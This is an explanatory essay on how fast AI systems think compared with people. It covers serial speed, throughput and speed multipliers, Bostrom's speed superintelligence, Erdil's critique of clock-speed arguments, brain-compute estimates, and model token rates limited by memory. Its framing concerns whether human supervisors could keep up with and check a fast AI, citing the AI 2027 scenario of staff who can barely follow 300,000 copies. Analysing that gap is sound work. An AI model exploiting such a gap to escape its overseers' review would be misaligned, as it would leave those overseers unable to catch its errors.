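# The speed gap between human researchers and computing hardware, and whether people can keep pace with a fast AI

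## What does it mean to say that a machine thinks faster than a person?

The electronic switches in a computer work far faster than the cells of a brain, and many writers on artificial intelligence have concluded that a machine able to do human work would also do it faster than any human could. Suppose a system is as able as a good research team but much faster, and its supervisors set it a problem in the morning. By the time they have read the first results, the system has built three more studies on them, and any error in the first results may well have carried over. The people who are supposed to direct such work or catch its mistakes would be unable to keep up.

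Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks readers of *The Adolescence of Technology* to picture a country of 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate. He writes that this country could take ten cognitive actions for each one of ours, because AI systems can run hundreds of times faster than humans. Presumably "hundreds" describes how fast a system runs and "ten" describes how much it gets done. Switching between these two measures makes the subject confusing.

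*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed scenario, in which an invented company has 300,000 copies (running instances) of an AI model at work by September 2027. The copies think at about 50 times human speed, and the company's human staff can barely follow what they do. This is a forecast written as a story, so it isn't evidence that such a thing will happen, but it puts numbers on several quantities that people tend to combine when they say "faster".

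### Neurons, clocks and tokens

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other neurons and sometimes sends its own. The signal is a brief electrical pulse that travels along a fibre to a junction called a synapse. There the sending cell releases chemicals that cross a small gap and raise or lower the receiving cell's voltage. The receiving cell adds up these changes and fires its own pulse if the total crosses a threshold. An engineer commenting under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay by Erdil, estimates that a neuron receives signals through roughly a thousand synapses. Billions of neurons do this at the same time, each with its own wiring and without a shared clock to synchronize them.

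A processor needs a shared timing signal because its transistors, which are tiny switches, take slightly different times to settle. A circuit called the clock supplies this signal as a regular pulse. At each pulse, the chip stores the switches' results and begins the next step. The clock rate is the number of pulses per second. It is millions of times higher than the rate at which neurons fire, but a single pulse rarely completes anything useful. Erdil points out that on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, fetching a number from the chip's own fast memory takes from about 30 to a few hundred pulses.

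Most of the AI systems at issue are language models, which read and write text in tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. To produce one token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers (Erdil takes about a hundred as typical), and each layer needs the output of the layer below it. The model then adds the new token to the text and runs the whole stack again, so work on token 500 cannot start until token 499 exists. When the text already exists, the model can process many of its tokens together.

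A single pass through a model's layers allows only a limited number of reasoning steps. A model that needs more steps has to write its intermediate results as tokens and read them back, which *AI 2027* compares to a person with short-term memory loss who keeps notes. Because each token depends on earlier ones, the speed at which such a model generates tokens in sequence limits how fast it can work through a long argument.

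### Serial speed, throughput and latency

Serial speed is how fast one chain of dependent steps runs, where each step needs the result of the last. In a kitchen, it is how quickly one cake gets from flour to icing. Throughput is how much work gets done per unit of time across all the chains running at once, such as the number of meals a restaurant makes per hour. Latency is the delay between asking for a step and having its result, like the forty minutes a cake spends in the oven. Nine cooks can make nine meals at once, but they cannot make one cake in a ninth of the time, because the batter has to be mixed before the cake can be baked, and the cake has to be baked before it can be iced.

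If every step has latency L, a chain of n dependent steps takes n × L. Running k such chains in parallel multiplies the throughput by k but doesn't change the time each chain takes. For example, a model that needs 20 milliseconds per token writes 50 tokens per second, so one copy takes 200 seconds to write an argument of 10,000 tokens. A thousand copies write a total of 50,000 tokens per second, but the argument still takes 200 seconds.

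Hardware owners can to some extent trade copies for serial speed, running fewer copies faster or more copies slower. *AI 2027* plots copies against tokens per second for its imagined company, which moves from 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed in March 2027 to 300,000 at 50 times in September. Kokotajlo and Lifland count the 200,000 copies as only 50,000 human-style coders, because each coder is several copies working together.

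Whether serial speed or the number of copies matters more depends on the task. The research organisation METR publishes its measurements of AI systems on a page titled *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A thousand copies of an AI could solve them all in the time one copy needs for one problem. METR contrasts this with debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Serial speed helps a lot with such debugging, but extra copies help much less than they do with the maths problems.

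### The speed multiplier and two kinds of time

The natural way to compare a machine's speed with a person's is to time both on a whole task. The speed multiplier is the time a skilled person needs for the task divided by the time the AI needs to do it equally well. If an analyst takes ten hours and the model takes twelve minutes, the multiplier is 50.

The definition includes "at the same quality" because a model with fewer layers produces tokens faster but produces worse ones, so writing speed alone would overstate how fast a weak model thinks. The multiplier can also be less than one. A comment under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives the example of chess programs in 1997, which on ordinary computers needed orders of magnitude more time to think than the best humans to play at their level.

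The multiplier also depends on who the AI is compared with. METR times skilled contractors who are new to each task, and warns that professionals who already know the project would probably finish sooner, which would make the multiplier smaller. A high multiplier also doesn't necessarily mean that the AI takes each step faster. METR finds that AI agents (models that act through software tools) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions. They often write a piece of code in one go and have less to look up.

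A multiplier converts between calendar time, which an outside clock measures, and subjective time, which is how long a person would need to do the same thinking. Calling this time "subjective" doesn't imply that the machine experiences anything. At a multiplier of 50, a year of thinking takes 365 ÷ 50 = 7.3 days, which is why *AI 2027* says that inside its imagined company "a year passes every week". The table applies the same division to other multipliers, counting a year as round-the-clock thought.

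| Speed multiplier | Calendar time for a year of thinking | Thinking done in one calendar hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.5 days | 10 hours |
| 50 | 7.3 days | about 2 days |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | about 6 weeks |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | about 14 months |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 114 years |

These figures understate the gap in one respect, because people do not think about their work round the clock. A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours, which a machine running continuously at a multiplier of 50 would complete in 40 hours. If its supervisors leave at six on Friday evening and return at nine on Monday morning, it will have done more than a year and a half of full-time work.

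The bottom rows of the table come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of the later discussion. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the relevant passage. A human mind copied into software and running 10,000 times faster than a brain would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom writes that a friend's dropped teacup would seem to the 10,000-fold mind to take several hours to reach the carpet, though a one-metre fall lasts about 0.45 seconds, which would seem like an hour and a quarter. He offers these speeds as illustrations and gives no reason in the passage to expect any one of them.

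Measuring a language model's subjective time requires a rate for converting tokens into human thought, and no rate is generally accepted. *AI 2027* assumes that humans think at ten words per second, so a machine running at 50 times human speed produces 500 words per second. If humans were assumed to think at five words per second, the same machine would be running at 100 times human speed. The ratio of words per second will match the speedup on real tasks only if the model needs about as many words as a person to reach the same result.

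The scenario also gives a "progress multiplier", the factor by which AI labour raises the rate of progress in AI methods. Readers can easily mistake it for a thinking speed. In March 2027 of the story, the copies run at 30 times human speed, but the company's methods improve only four times faster than they otherwise would.

### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's book distinguishes three ways a machine's intellect might exceed a person's, and speed is one of them. Short wiki entries on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, summarise his definitions. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* describes a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence* describes a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation.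 The third form, defined in Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence*, is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". The usual analogy for quality is the difference between humans and other animals, since no one expects a chimpanzee to arrive at calculus by thinking for longer.

*Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, uses the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. It then compares speed with numbers on the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel finish only a little sooner than one. A group can work only on tasks it can divide, loses time to communication between its members, and cannot produce a single item as quickly as one fast mind.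 This suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well.

The summary itself raises an obvious objection, that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches and often think better for it. It answers that one fast mind could try varied approaches one after another. That works in principle, but it assumes the mind can really set aside its first way of looking at a problem, and a hundred copies of one model may struggle to do this too. Bostrom thinks the three forms differ mainly in what they can do directly. Their indirect reach is the same, in his view, because any of them could in time build the others.

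The distinction helps in reading claims about people being left behind. The system in *AI 2027* has all three advantages, with 300,000 copies that run at 50 times human speed and are each better at AI research than any human. Speed is only part of the difficulty for its supervisors. They would have trouble following even one copy at human speed, because the work is beyond them, and they would have trouble following 300,000 ordinary researchers at human speed, because no one could read that much.

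### What a time horizon measures

People also often quote a model's time horizon as a speed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR has updated it since. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The calculation does not include how long the model takes.

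A ten-hour horizon means that a model can replace ten hours of serial human labour with a 50% chance of success. People misread it as the time the model can work alone, a mistake that one of the original paper's main authors lists first in a note on the measure's limits (METR, 2026). The model usually needs much less time than the person did. Two models could share a ten-hour horizon while one finishes such tasks in twelve minutes and the other in twenty hours, giving them speed multipliers of 50 and one half.

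A model can also fail at tasks shorter than its horizon. When METR tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, on tasks close to its horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Horizons have grown mainly because models have become more reliable and better at recovering from mistakes, reasoning logically and using tools, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. None of these improvements is a gain in speed as this section defines it. To do six weeks of one researcher's work in an hour, a system would need a horizon of at least six weeks and, at 40 hours a week, a speed multiplier of 240. Progress on one does not automatically bring progress on the other.

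## Do transistor and neuron speeds show that AI can think a million times faster?

Comparing transistor and neuron speeds helps in judging what engineers could in principle build, but it is a much weaker guide to how fast any particular AI thinks. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even a busy neuron fires only a few hundred times. People who claim that machines could think a million times faster than humans usually start from this comparison and infer that a mind made of transistors should run faster by roughly the same ratio. However, one transistor switch and one neuron pulse perform very different amounts of computation.

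### Where the million comes from

The best-known version of this argument is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in a passage that the research group AI Impacts reprints as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He puts a neuron's peak rate at about 200 pulses per second (200 hertz, or Hz) and a processor's clock rate at about 2 billion cycles per second (2 gigahertz, or GHz), which is 10 million times higher. Processors can also exchange signals as light, at 300 million metres per second, which is 2.5 million times faster than the 120 metres per second or less at which axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's pulses, conduct.

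Bostrom infers from these figures that anything the brain does in under a second cannot take much more than a hundred steps in sequence, because neurons are slow. The brain therefore has to rely on huge numbers of neurons working at once. He adds that slow axons limit how large a brain can be while still acting as one unit. If any two parts must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a biological brain has to fit into about a tenth of a cubic metre, while an electronic one could be the size of a dwarf planet.

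Both biological figures are maximums. *Numbers* (Ross, 2011) reports that the fastest signals in the human body travel along a motor neuron in the spinal cord at 268 miles per hour, or about 120 metres per second. Signals from some sensory receptors in the skin, which lack the insulation that speeds signals up, travel at only one mile per hour. Each synapse also adds a delay of at least half a millisecond, according to an article in The Conversation, so crossing a hundred in a row delays a signal by at least 50 milliseconds.

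Most neurons also fire far less often than 200 times a second. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* gives a best guess that the average neuron fires 0.1 to 2 times a second. Many recordings suggest much higher rates because researchers tend to pick up the active cells and miss the roughly 90% that are nearly silent. The speed of each step of a thought depends on how soon one neuron can respond to another, and a neuron that rarely fires can still respond quickly, so the low average doesn't make each step slower.

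Other writers choose slightly different figures and arrive at a million. *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay, takes 1,000 Hz as the upper firing rate and 1 GHz as the clock rate. An earlier essay, *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, imagines chips with circuits laid out like a brain's, on which a thought would take about a thousand clock pulses or fewer. Such a mind would run a million times faster than ours. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) also gives a figure of a million in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008), but he claims that a brain this fast is physically possible and does not forecast one.

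The ratio depends heavily on which neuron figure one picks, as the table shows.

| Neuron's firing rate | Chip's clock rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Hz, upper limit (*Brain Efficiency*) | 1 GHz | 1 million |
| 200 Hz, peak (Bostrom) | 2 GHz | 10 million |
| 1 Hz, within the average range (AI Impacts) | 2 GHz | 2 billion |

### Allowing a thousand operations for each spike

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make a more cautious version of the argument. They start from a billion transistor operations per second and a hundred spikes (pulses) per second for an unusually fast neuron, a ratio of 10 million. They suppose that a machine needs 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one spike, so it would think 10,000 times faster than a person.

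*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, explains this claim using an imagined circuit. The circuit stores which neurons are firing at a given moment, and its fixed wiring works out which will fire next. If each neuron were simply on or off, the circuit could run at the speed of its transistors. Real spikes vary in strength and in how quickly they rise and fade, so Yudkowsky and Soares allow hundreds of transistors per neuron and let those transistors change state 1,000 times in a row for every spike. They consider this allowance generous.

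The If Anyone Builds It supplement also states some limits of its estimate. The figure does not predict what it would take to simulate a neuron down to its chemistry, and the circuit with fixed wiring could not learn. The 1,000 operations cover passing on a spike but not the calculation that determines whether a neuron fires. The supplement says only that it would be surprising if that calculation needed well over a thousand steps in sequence, since biological computation tends to do many things at once. It acknowledges that scientists have no agreed figure for how many transistors the calculation would take. An important part of the 10,000 therefore rests on an untested judgement about neurons.

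The passage set off an online debate soon after the book came out. One person withdrew an earlier objection that the argument was invalid, but a second critic thought the objection should stand. He argued that a transistor operation does so little that a spike might need far more than 1,000 of them, possibly billions. Defenders replied that he was counting transistors that work in parallel. These make a circuit bigger but not necessarily slower, because only steps that wait for one another take extra time. On an ordinary processor, multiplying two numbers can take around eight clock pulses, so 1,000 pulses leave room for more than a hundred multiplications in a row. The critic accepted the point about sequence, but added that a machine with such serial speed might need a large cluster of chips, so one could no longer treat a single chip as roughly equivalent to a single person.

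Much of the trouble came from the authors' remark that the figure of 10,000 would hold even on "modern hardware". The claim is defensible if the phrase means transistors of the kind that factories now make, wired in whatever way suits the job, but it is wrong by a wide margin if it means the AI chips and language models that companies run. The supplement's discussion of hard-wired circuitry fits the first meaning, but a reader of the book could easily have assumed the second.

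### From clock pulses to tokens

Ege Erdil had worked out what follows from the second meaning a year earlier, in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. His calculation begins with matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work. At each layer, the chip multiplies a list of numbers representing the text so far by a large grid of stored numbers, the model's weights.

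Erdil uses the A100, an Nvidia GPU with a top clock rate of 1.41 GHz. Even the smallest matrix multiplication on this chip takes about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second), because the chip has to start the job and fetch the numbers from memory before doing any arithmetic. A multiplication that keeps most of the chip's arithmetic units busy takes at least about 100 microseconds. Each of a model's hundred or so layers needs at least two of these multiplications, one after the other. One token then takes 200 × 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds, so one chain of text grows by about 50 tokens per second.

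| Event | Time | Clock pulses at 1.41 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| One pulse | 0.7 nanoseconds | 1 |
| Smallest matrix multiplication | 4.5 microseconds | about 6,300 |
| Efficient matrix multiplication | 100 microseconds | 141,000 |
| One token | 20 milliseconds | about 28 million |

The last row shows that producing a single token uses up the chip's speed advantage over a neuron. By Bostrom's ratio, the chip goes through 10 million clock pulses for each firing of a neuron, but it needs almost three times that many to produce one token.

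The figure of 50 tokens per second assumes that the owner wants to keep the arithmetic units busy, which yields the most tokens for the money. It is not a hard limit, even for this chip. At the 4.5-microsecond minimum, 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which works out to about 1,100 tokens per second. But a multiplication that small could not cover a whole layer of a large model, so the owner would have to divide each layer among many chips and wait while they exchanged results. Erdil's number describes a sensible way to run the hardware of that time, and the existence of faster services doesn't mean his reasoning was wrong.

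Erdil makes the same point by comparing writing with arithmetic. A fast typist writes perhaps one word per second, and he puts a model's 50 tokens per second at about 20 words, which makes the model about 20 times faster. At multiplying two 32-bit numbers (whole numbers of up to about ten digits), computers are at least 10 billion times faster than people. The transistors are the same in both cases, so we can't predict from their speed alone how much faster a computer will be at another task, such as designing an experiment.

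A commenter replied that the objection applies equally to brains, since a single firing of a neuron doesn't complete a useful piece of thinking either. This is fair, and it suggests comparing steps of a more similar size. Bostrom's limit allows a brain roughly 100 sequential steps per second, while Erdil's model performs 10,000 sequential matrix multiplications per second. The model would be 100 times faster if one multiplication did about as much towards a thought as one round of neural firing, but nobody knows whether it does. Still, a factor of 100 is close to the 10 to 100 times human speed that several of Erdil's commenters expected from future AI, and far below 10 million.

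### How much a brain computes

Erdil thinks the comparison should use arithmetic operations per second, a measure of throughput, rather than serial speed. He estimates the brain's capacity as equivalent to about 10^15 operations per second, similar to that of an H100, the successor to the A100, though the brain runs on 20 watts and the H100 on 700. A leading model in 2024 needed between 10^11 and 10^12 operations per token, so by this count a brain has enough capacity for 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. Erdil concludes that the models of the time did not think faster than humans in any meaningful sense, though they were much better at doing many things at once.

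However, total capacity doesn't show how fast a system can work through a chain of steps that each depend on the last. A brain limited to about 100 sequential steps per second would need two seconds to complete the 200 steps of a single token, no matter how much it could do in parallel. Erdil's count is a good measure of how much thinking a given set of chips can do, but it doesn't settle how quickly one of them could finish a long argument.

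The figure for the brain is also very uncertain. The most thorough attempt to estimate it is Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after talks with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith tried four methods:

- Estimate how much arithmetic it would take to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what it can do.
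- Take a part of the brain whose function existing software already approximates, such as part of the visual system, and scale up to the whole.
- Work out a ceiling from the brain's energy supply, since physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a unit of information.
- Use the amount of communication inside the brain as evidence of how much it computes.

Carlsmith gives most weight to the first method, which suggests that somewhere between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second would be enough. At the low end, an H100 could do the arithmetic of a hundred brains, and at the high end it would take a hundred H100s to match one brain. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and gives a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He stresses that he is not a neuroscientist and that the field has no consensus.

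These are also estimates of how much computation would suffice, given the right software, not how much the brain "really" does. One of Erdil's commenters objected that a chip's rating describes results it can output, while the brain's figure describes the computation needed to simulate its internal workings, and that a program might reach the same conclusions with far less arithmetic. Carlsmith likewise warns that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way.

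Carlsmith points out that, besides doing enough arithmetic, a machine to match the brain would need enough memory and would have to move information fast enough. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains and computers on internal communication, using a benchmark that counts the links in a network a machine can follow each second. AI Impacts estimates the brain's rate at between 18 trillion and 640 trillion links per second, as much as ten times what the supercomputers of the time could do. Those machines were closer to the brain, or ahead of it, in arithmetic. So even in capacity, whether a computer matches a brain depends on what one measures.

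### A circuit for every connection

An engineer who works on AI chips accepted Erdil's account of current hardware but thought it missed what people could build. A GPU is slow per token partly because it reuses the same arithmetic units for different parts of the model, while the brain has separate physical machinery for every connection. A chip designer could do the same by giving each connection in the network its own small circuit to multiply the incoming signal by a weight and add the result to a running total. All the connections in a layer could then work at once, without waiting for weights to arrive from memory.

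The engineer estimated how much silicon a network of 175 billion weights would need. An H100 has the equivalent of about 564,000 such circuits, so the network would need as much silicon as about 310,000 H100s. It would run 1 to 2 million times faster than a brain, if we take the brain's "clock" to be 1,000 to 2,000 pulses per second. He thought that factories could make the parts with 2024 technology but that nobody would, because slower systems that share their hardware produce far more value from the same silicon and electricity.

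Erdil answered that the plan would fail because signals would have to travel too far. He considered a larger network with 10^15 of these circuits, ten times the 100 trillion synapses that Ross gives as the minimum for a human brain. The silicon would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes about 3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so a clock that had to keep the whole area in step could tick only about 300,000 times a second. That is about 300 times faster than a brain at 1 kilohertz, rather than a million times, and the advantage shrinks further if signals have to cross the area more than once per tick.

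The engineer replied that no one would run the whole system on a single clock. He would divide it among about 10,000 chips, each with its own clock, group the chips so that neighbours handle the same layer, and connect them with light. Another commenter agreed that the clocks could stay fast while messages between regions took more pulses to arrive. Erdil responded that the delay per token would be about the same, and he is right that a fast clock doesn't help a layer that hasn't yet received its input.

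Distance matters less in a smaller network, though. Erdil's two square kilometres are for the larger one. By his figure for the area of an H100, the silicon for 175 billion weights would cover about 310 square metres, and light crosses a square of that size in about 60 nanoseconds. Even if a signal had to cross it 200 times for each token, the total would be 12 microseconds, compared with 20 milliseconds in Erdil's calculation for a GPU. This is a rough lower limit because it leaves out the time for the arithmetic and for converting signals to light and back. Still, it suggests that distance alone would not prevent a machine of this kind from running hundreds of times faster than the GPUs of 2024. A network of that size may not be capable of human-level work, which the engineer himself thought would probably take many more weights.

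### Heat, memory and the speed of a real system

Power is the other physical limit. A commenter on Erdil's essay compared the power chips and brains use per unit of volume. A desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, counting only a layer a millimetre thick, and a brain about 0.01. The commenter took this 100,000-fold difference to suggest that the brain's computations could run much faster in silicon, since chip designers have usually used extra power to raise the clock rate. But chips use much of the extra power because they do the same work less efficiently. By Erdil's figures, an H100 uses 35 times as much power as a brain for about the same amount of arithmetic.

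The brain may be slow because slowness saves energy. According to *Brain Efficiency*, the brain already works close to the physical limits for a machine of its kind, and its power use would rise in proportion to its speed. An artificial equivalent would use about 10 watts at 1 kilohertz, 10 kilowatts if it ran a thousand times faster, and 10 megawatts if it ran a million times faster. A brain-sized machine using 10 megawatts would be hotter than the surface of the sun. A data centre can supply that much power and cool the machine by spreading it out, but signals then have further to travel, which brings back the problem Erdil raised. A brain that runs a million times faster may therefore be physically possible, as Yudkowsky claimed, but too big to fit on a desk and not worth the electricity.

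Limited memory can lead owners to use fast chips to run many copies of a network at once rather than one copy faster. *Brain Efficiency* gives the example of a brain-sized network running on GPUs from 2021. One GPU could do the arithmetic at the brain's slow pace, but it has less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold the network. Holding it takes about 1,000 GPUs, which together can do enough arithmetic to run 1,000 copies at once, each at about the speed of a brain.

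The hardware comparison shows that human thinking speed is far below the physical limit. Even Erdil's kilometre-wide machine would have a clock 300 times faster than the brain's, and a smaller or better arranged one might be much faster still. But estimating the speed of an actual AI also requires knowing how many sequential steps it needs to produce a thought of a given quality, and how much hardware its owner is willing to devote to each copy, neither of which can be worked out from transistor speed. For existing systems, it is easier to time them on work that people also do.

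## How fast do today's AI systems work compared with people?

Leading AI models write 13 to 18 times faster than people read. But at their most careful settings, some take longer to produce a short answer than an average typist would take to copy it. Text is the easiest work to compare because both people and language models read and write it.

### Reading, speaking and typing

People type more slowly than they speak, and speak more slowly than they read. A Finnish team that analysed 136 million keystrokes from 168,000 volunteers found an average typing speed of 51 words per minute (The New York Times, 2024), and only a small fraction of the volunteers reached 120. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses 160 words per minute for speech, which is the pace that guidelines recommend for narrating a presentation, so lively conversation may well be faster. *Where Should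 Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives 238 words per minute as the speed at which a native speaker of American English reads non-fiction.

These are speeds for handling text, and a person who first has to work out what to write is much slower.

### Ten bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, compared activities as different as typing and video games by converting them all to bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They estimated a person's rate from the number of different actions the person could have taken in the time, counting only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that a typist's choice of key counts as information because it changes the text, but how hard the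 typist hits the key does not count.

An advanced typist copies 120 words per minute, or 2 words per second. A keystroke would carry several bits if every key were equally likely, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one. With five characters to a word, the typist's rate is

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

People take in information slowly even when finger speed doesn't limit them. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube for a few seconds and then solves it without seeing it. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. A recent record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second,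 and another who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5.

The figure of 10 bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's own table gives 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech. The speech figure also depends on whether one counts the information in the sounds or in the words. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites estimates of 39 bits per second for the sounds and about 13 for the words.

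Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make the total vastly higher. He and a colleague, Pruszynski, made a similar case in a published comment. According to Xie and Alanwar, the two argue that unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system. But Sauerbrei finds the estimate convincing for conscious tasks and memories, which are the relevant activities for a comparison with language models.

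Zheng and Meister argue that people only seem to take in a whole scene at a glance. Vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, and the rest seems detailed because people can look at any part of it whenever they like. This is their reply to another objection, that a glance at a scene must take in far more than 10 bits.

A bigger limitation for judging AI is that the estimate measures a person's output but leaves out how much thinking produced it. A mathematician who spends a whole morning on one line of a proof has a rate close to zero.

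If a token is worth about 0.75 words, the typist's formula gives it 3.75 bits, so a model that writes 50 tokens per second runs at about 190 bits per second, and one that writes 1,000 runs at 3,750. Zheng and Meister also expect machines to operate at kilobits per second, and they advise people to stay out of environments built for such machines, just as snails should stay off highways. Clark, in *Import AI 384*, his newsletter on AI research, took this as support for the view that the best argument for AI risk is the difference in thinking speed. But when a person and a model are both writing English, the gap in bits per second is just the gap in words per minute in other units, and it doesn't depend on whether the model's text is correct.

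Human senses don't explain the estimated rate of about 10 bits per second, since the light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister attribute much of the gap to people's ability to follow only one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. If they are right, a direct link between brain and computer would do little to help people keep up with a fast AI. Zheng and Meister predict that Elon Musk, who started Neuralink to build such a link, would communicate through it at about 10 bits per second.

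### How fast leading models read and write

The best independent figures for AI come from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares more than 250 models. At 0.75 words per token, one token per second is 45 words per minute, so 50 tokens per second is 2,250 words per minute and 1,000 tokens per second is 45,000. The table applies this conversion to the highest-scoring models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in autumn 2026, and to the fastest model on the leaderboard.

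| Activity or model | Tokens per second | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Average typist | – | 51 |
| Advanced typist | – | 120 |
| Recommended narration | – | 160 |
| Reading non-fiction | – | 238 |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum setting) | 67 | about 3,000 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high setting) | 89 | about 4,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum setting) | 94 | about 4,200 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | about 71,000 |

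These leading models are not much faster than the 50 tokens per second that Erdil calculated in 2024. Much faster models exist, but they tend to be weaker. The second-fastest model, Mercury 2.5, writes 1,178 tokens per second, but neither it nor Celeris-1 has a score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a combined measure of ability. The fastest model with a score, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, writes 428 tokens per second and scores 14, compared with 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

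Models read far faster than they write because they can process many tokens of an existing text at once. The team behind vLLM, free software for running language models, reports that one service using it began to answer a 10,000-token prompt in under a second. A person would need more than half an hour to read a prompt that long, which is about 7,500 words. People read only about one and a half times as fast as they speak, so using that ratio to estimate a model's reading speed from its writing speed would give a figure that is far too low.

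Models are still slow to react in conversation, however. *Ultra Instinct*, an essay by an engineer at the robot maker 1X, puts the usual delay before a model's first token at about half a second. That allows one or two reactions per second, while the essay estimates that people in conversation react five to ten times per second. The shortest delay on Artificial Analysis' list is 0.43 seconds, so a model that writes a page in a few seconds can still be slower than a person to react to an interruption.

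### Fetching the weights

Memory is the main reason models don't write faster. A chip can hold only a small part of a large model next to its arithmetic units, so it has to fetch the weights from separate memory. When it reads a prompt, it can fetch a weight once and use it on thousands of tokens, but when it writes for one user, it has to fetch every weight it needs again for each new token. This is why *SiFAR* (2026) describes reading a prompt as limited by arithmetic and writing an answer as limited by memory.

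The minimum time per token is therefore the size of the weights in bytes divided by the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates this minimum for a small model with 7 billion weights running on an A100. At two bytes each, the weights take up 14 gigabytes. The A100's memory delivers 2,039 gigabytes per second, so each token takes at least about 7 milliseconds, and a single chain of text can grow by no more than about 145 tokens per second. The arithmetic units could handle on the order of 10,000 tokens per second, so they are idle almost all the time.

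Real systems run slower than their calculated limits. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) reports that a model with 1.5 billion weights on a consumer graphics card peaked at 200 results per second, compared with a calculated maximum of 316.

Developers can raise a model's maximum speed by designing it to use only some of its weights for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. This helps explain how such a large model can write 78 tokens per second. The gain is smaller when a chip serves many users at once, because their tokens may need different weights.

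### Waiting for other chips

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so its owner divides each layer among several chips. This speeds up the fetching, since each chip reads only its own share of the weights. But the chips then have to wait for one another while they combine their results. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, combine these effects in one formula:

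time per token = the longer of arithmetic time and memory time + waiting time

Davies and colleagues estimate how fast Meta's Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion weights, can run on chips similar to Nvidia's recent GPUs. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 405 gigabytes. If 128 chips share it, each with memory that delivers 4,000 gigabytes per second, they can read all the weights in 405 ÷ 512,000 seconds, or 0.79 milliseconds. The chips also combine their results three times per layer. Davies and colleagues allow 1.5 microseconds each time, which adds up to 0.57 milliseconds over the model's 126 layers. The total is 1.36 milliseconds per token, or about 740 tokens per second. Davies and colleagues' own calculation gives 776.

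| Chips sharing the model | Highest speed for one user, in tokens per second | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86 | about 3,900 |
| 32 | 290 | about 13,000 |
| 128 | 776 | about 35,000 |

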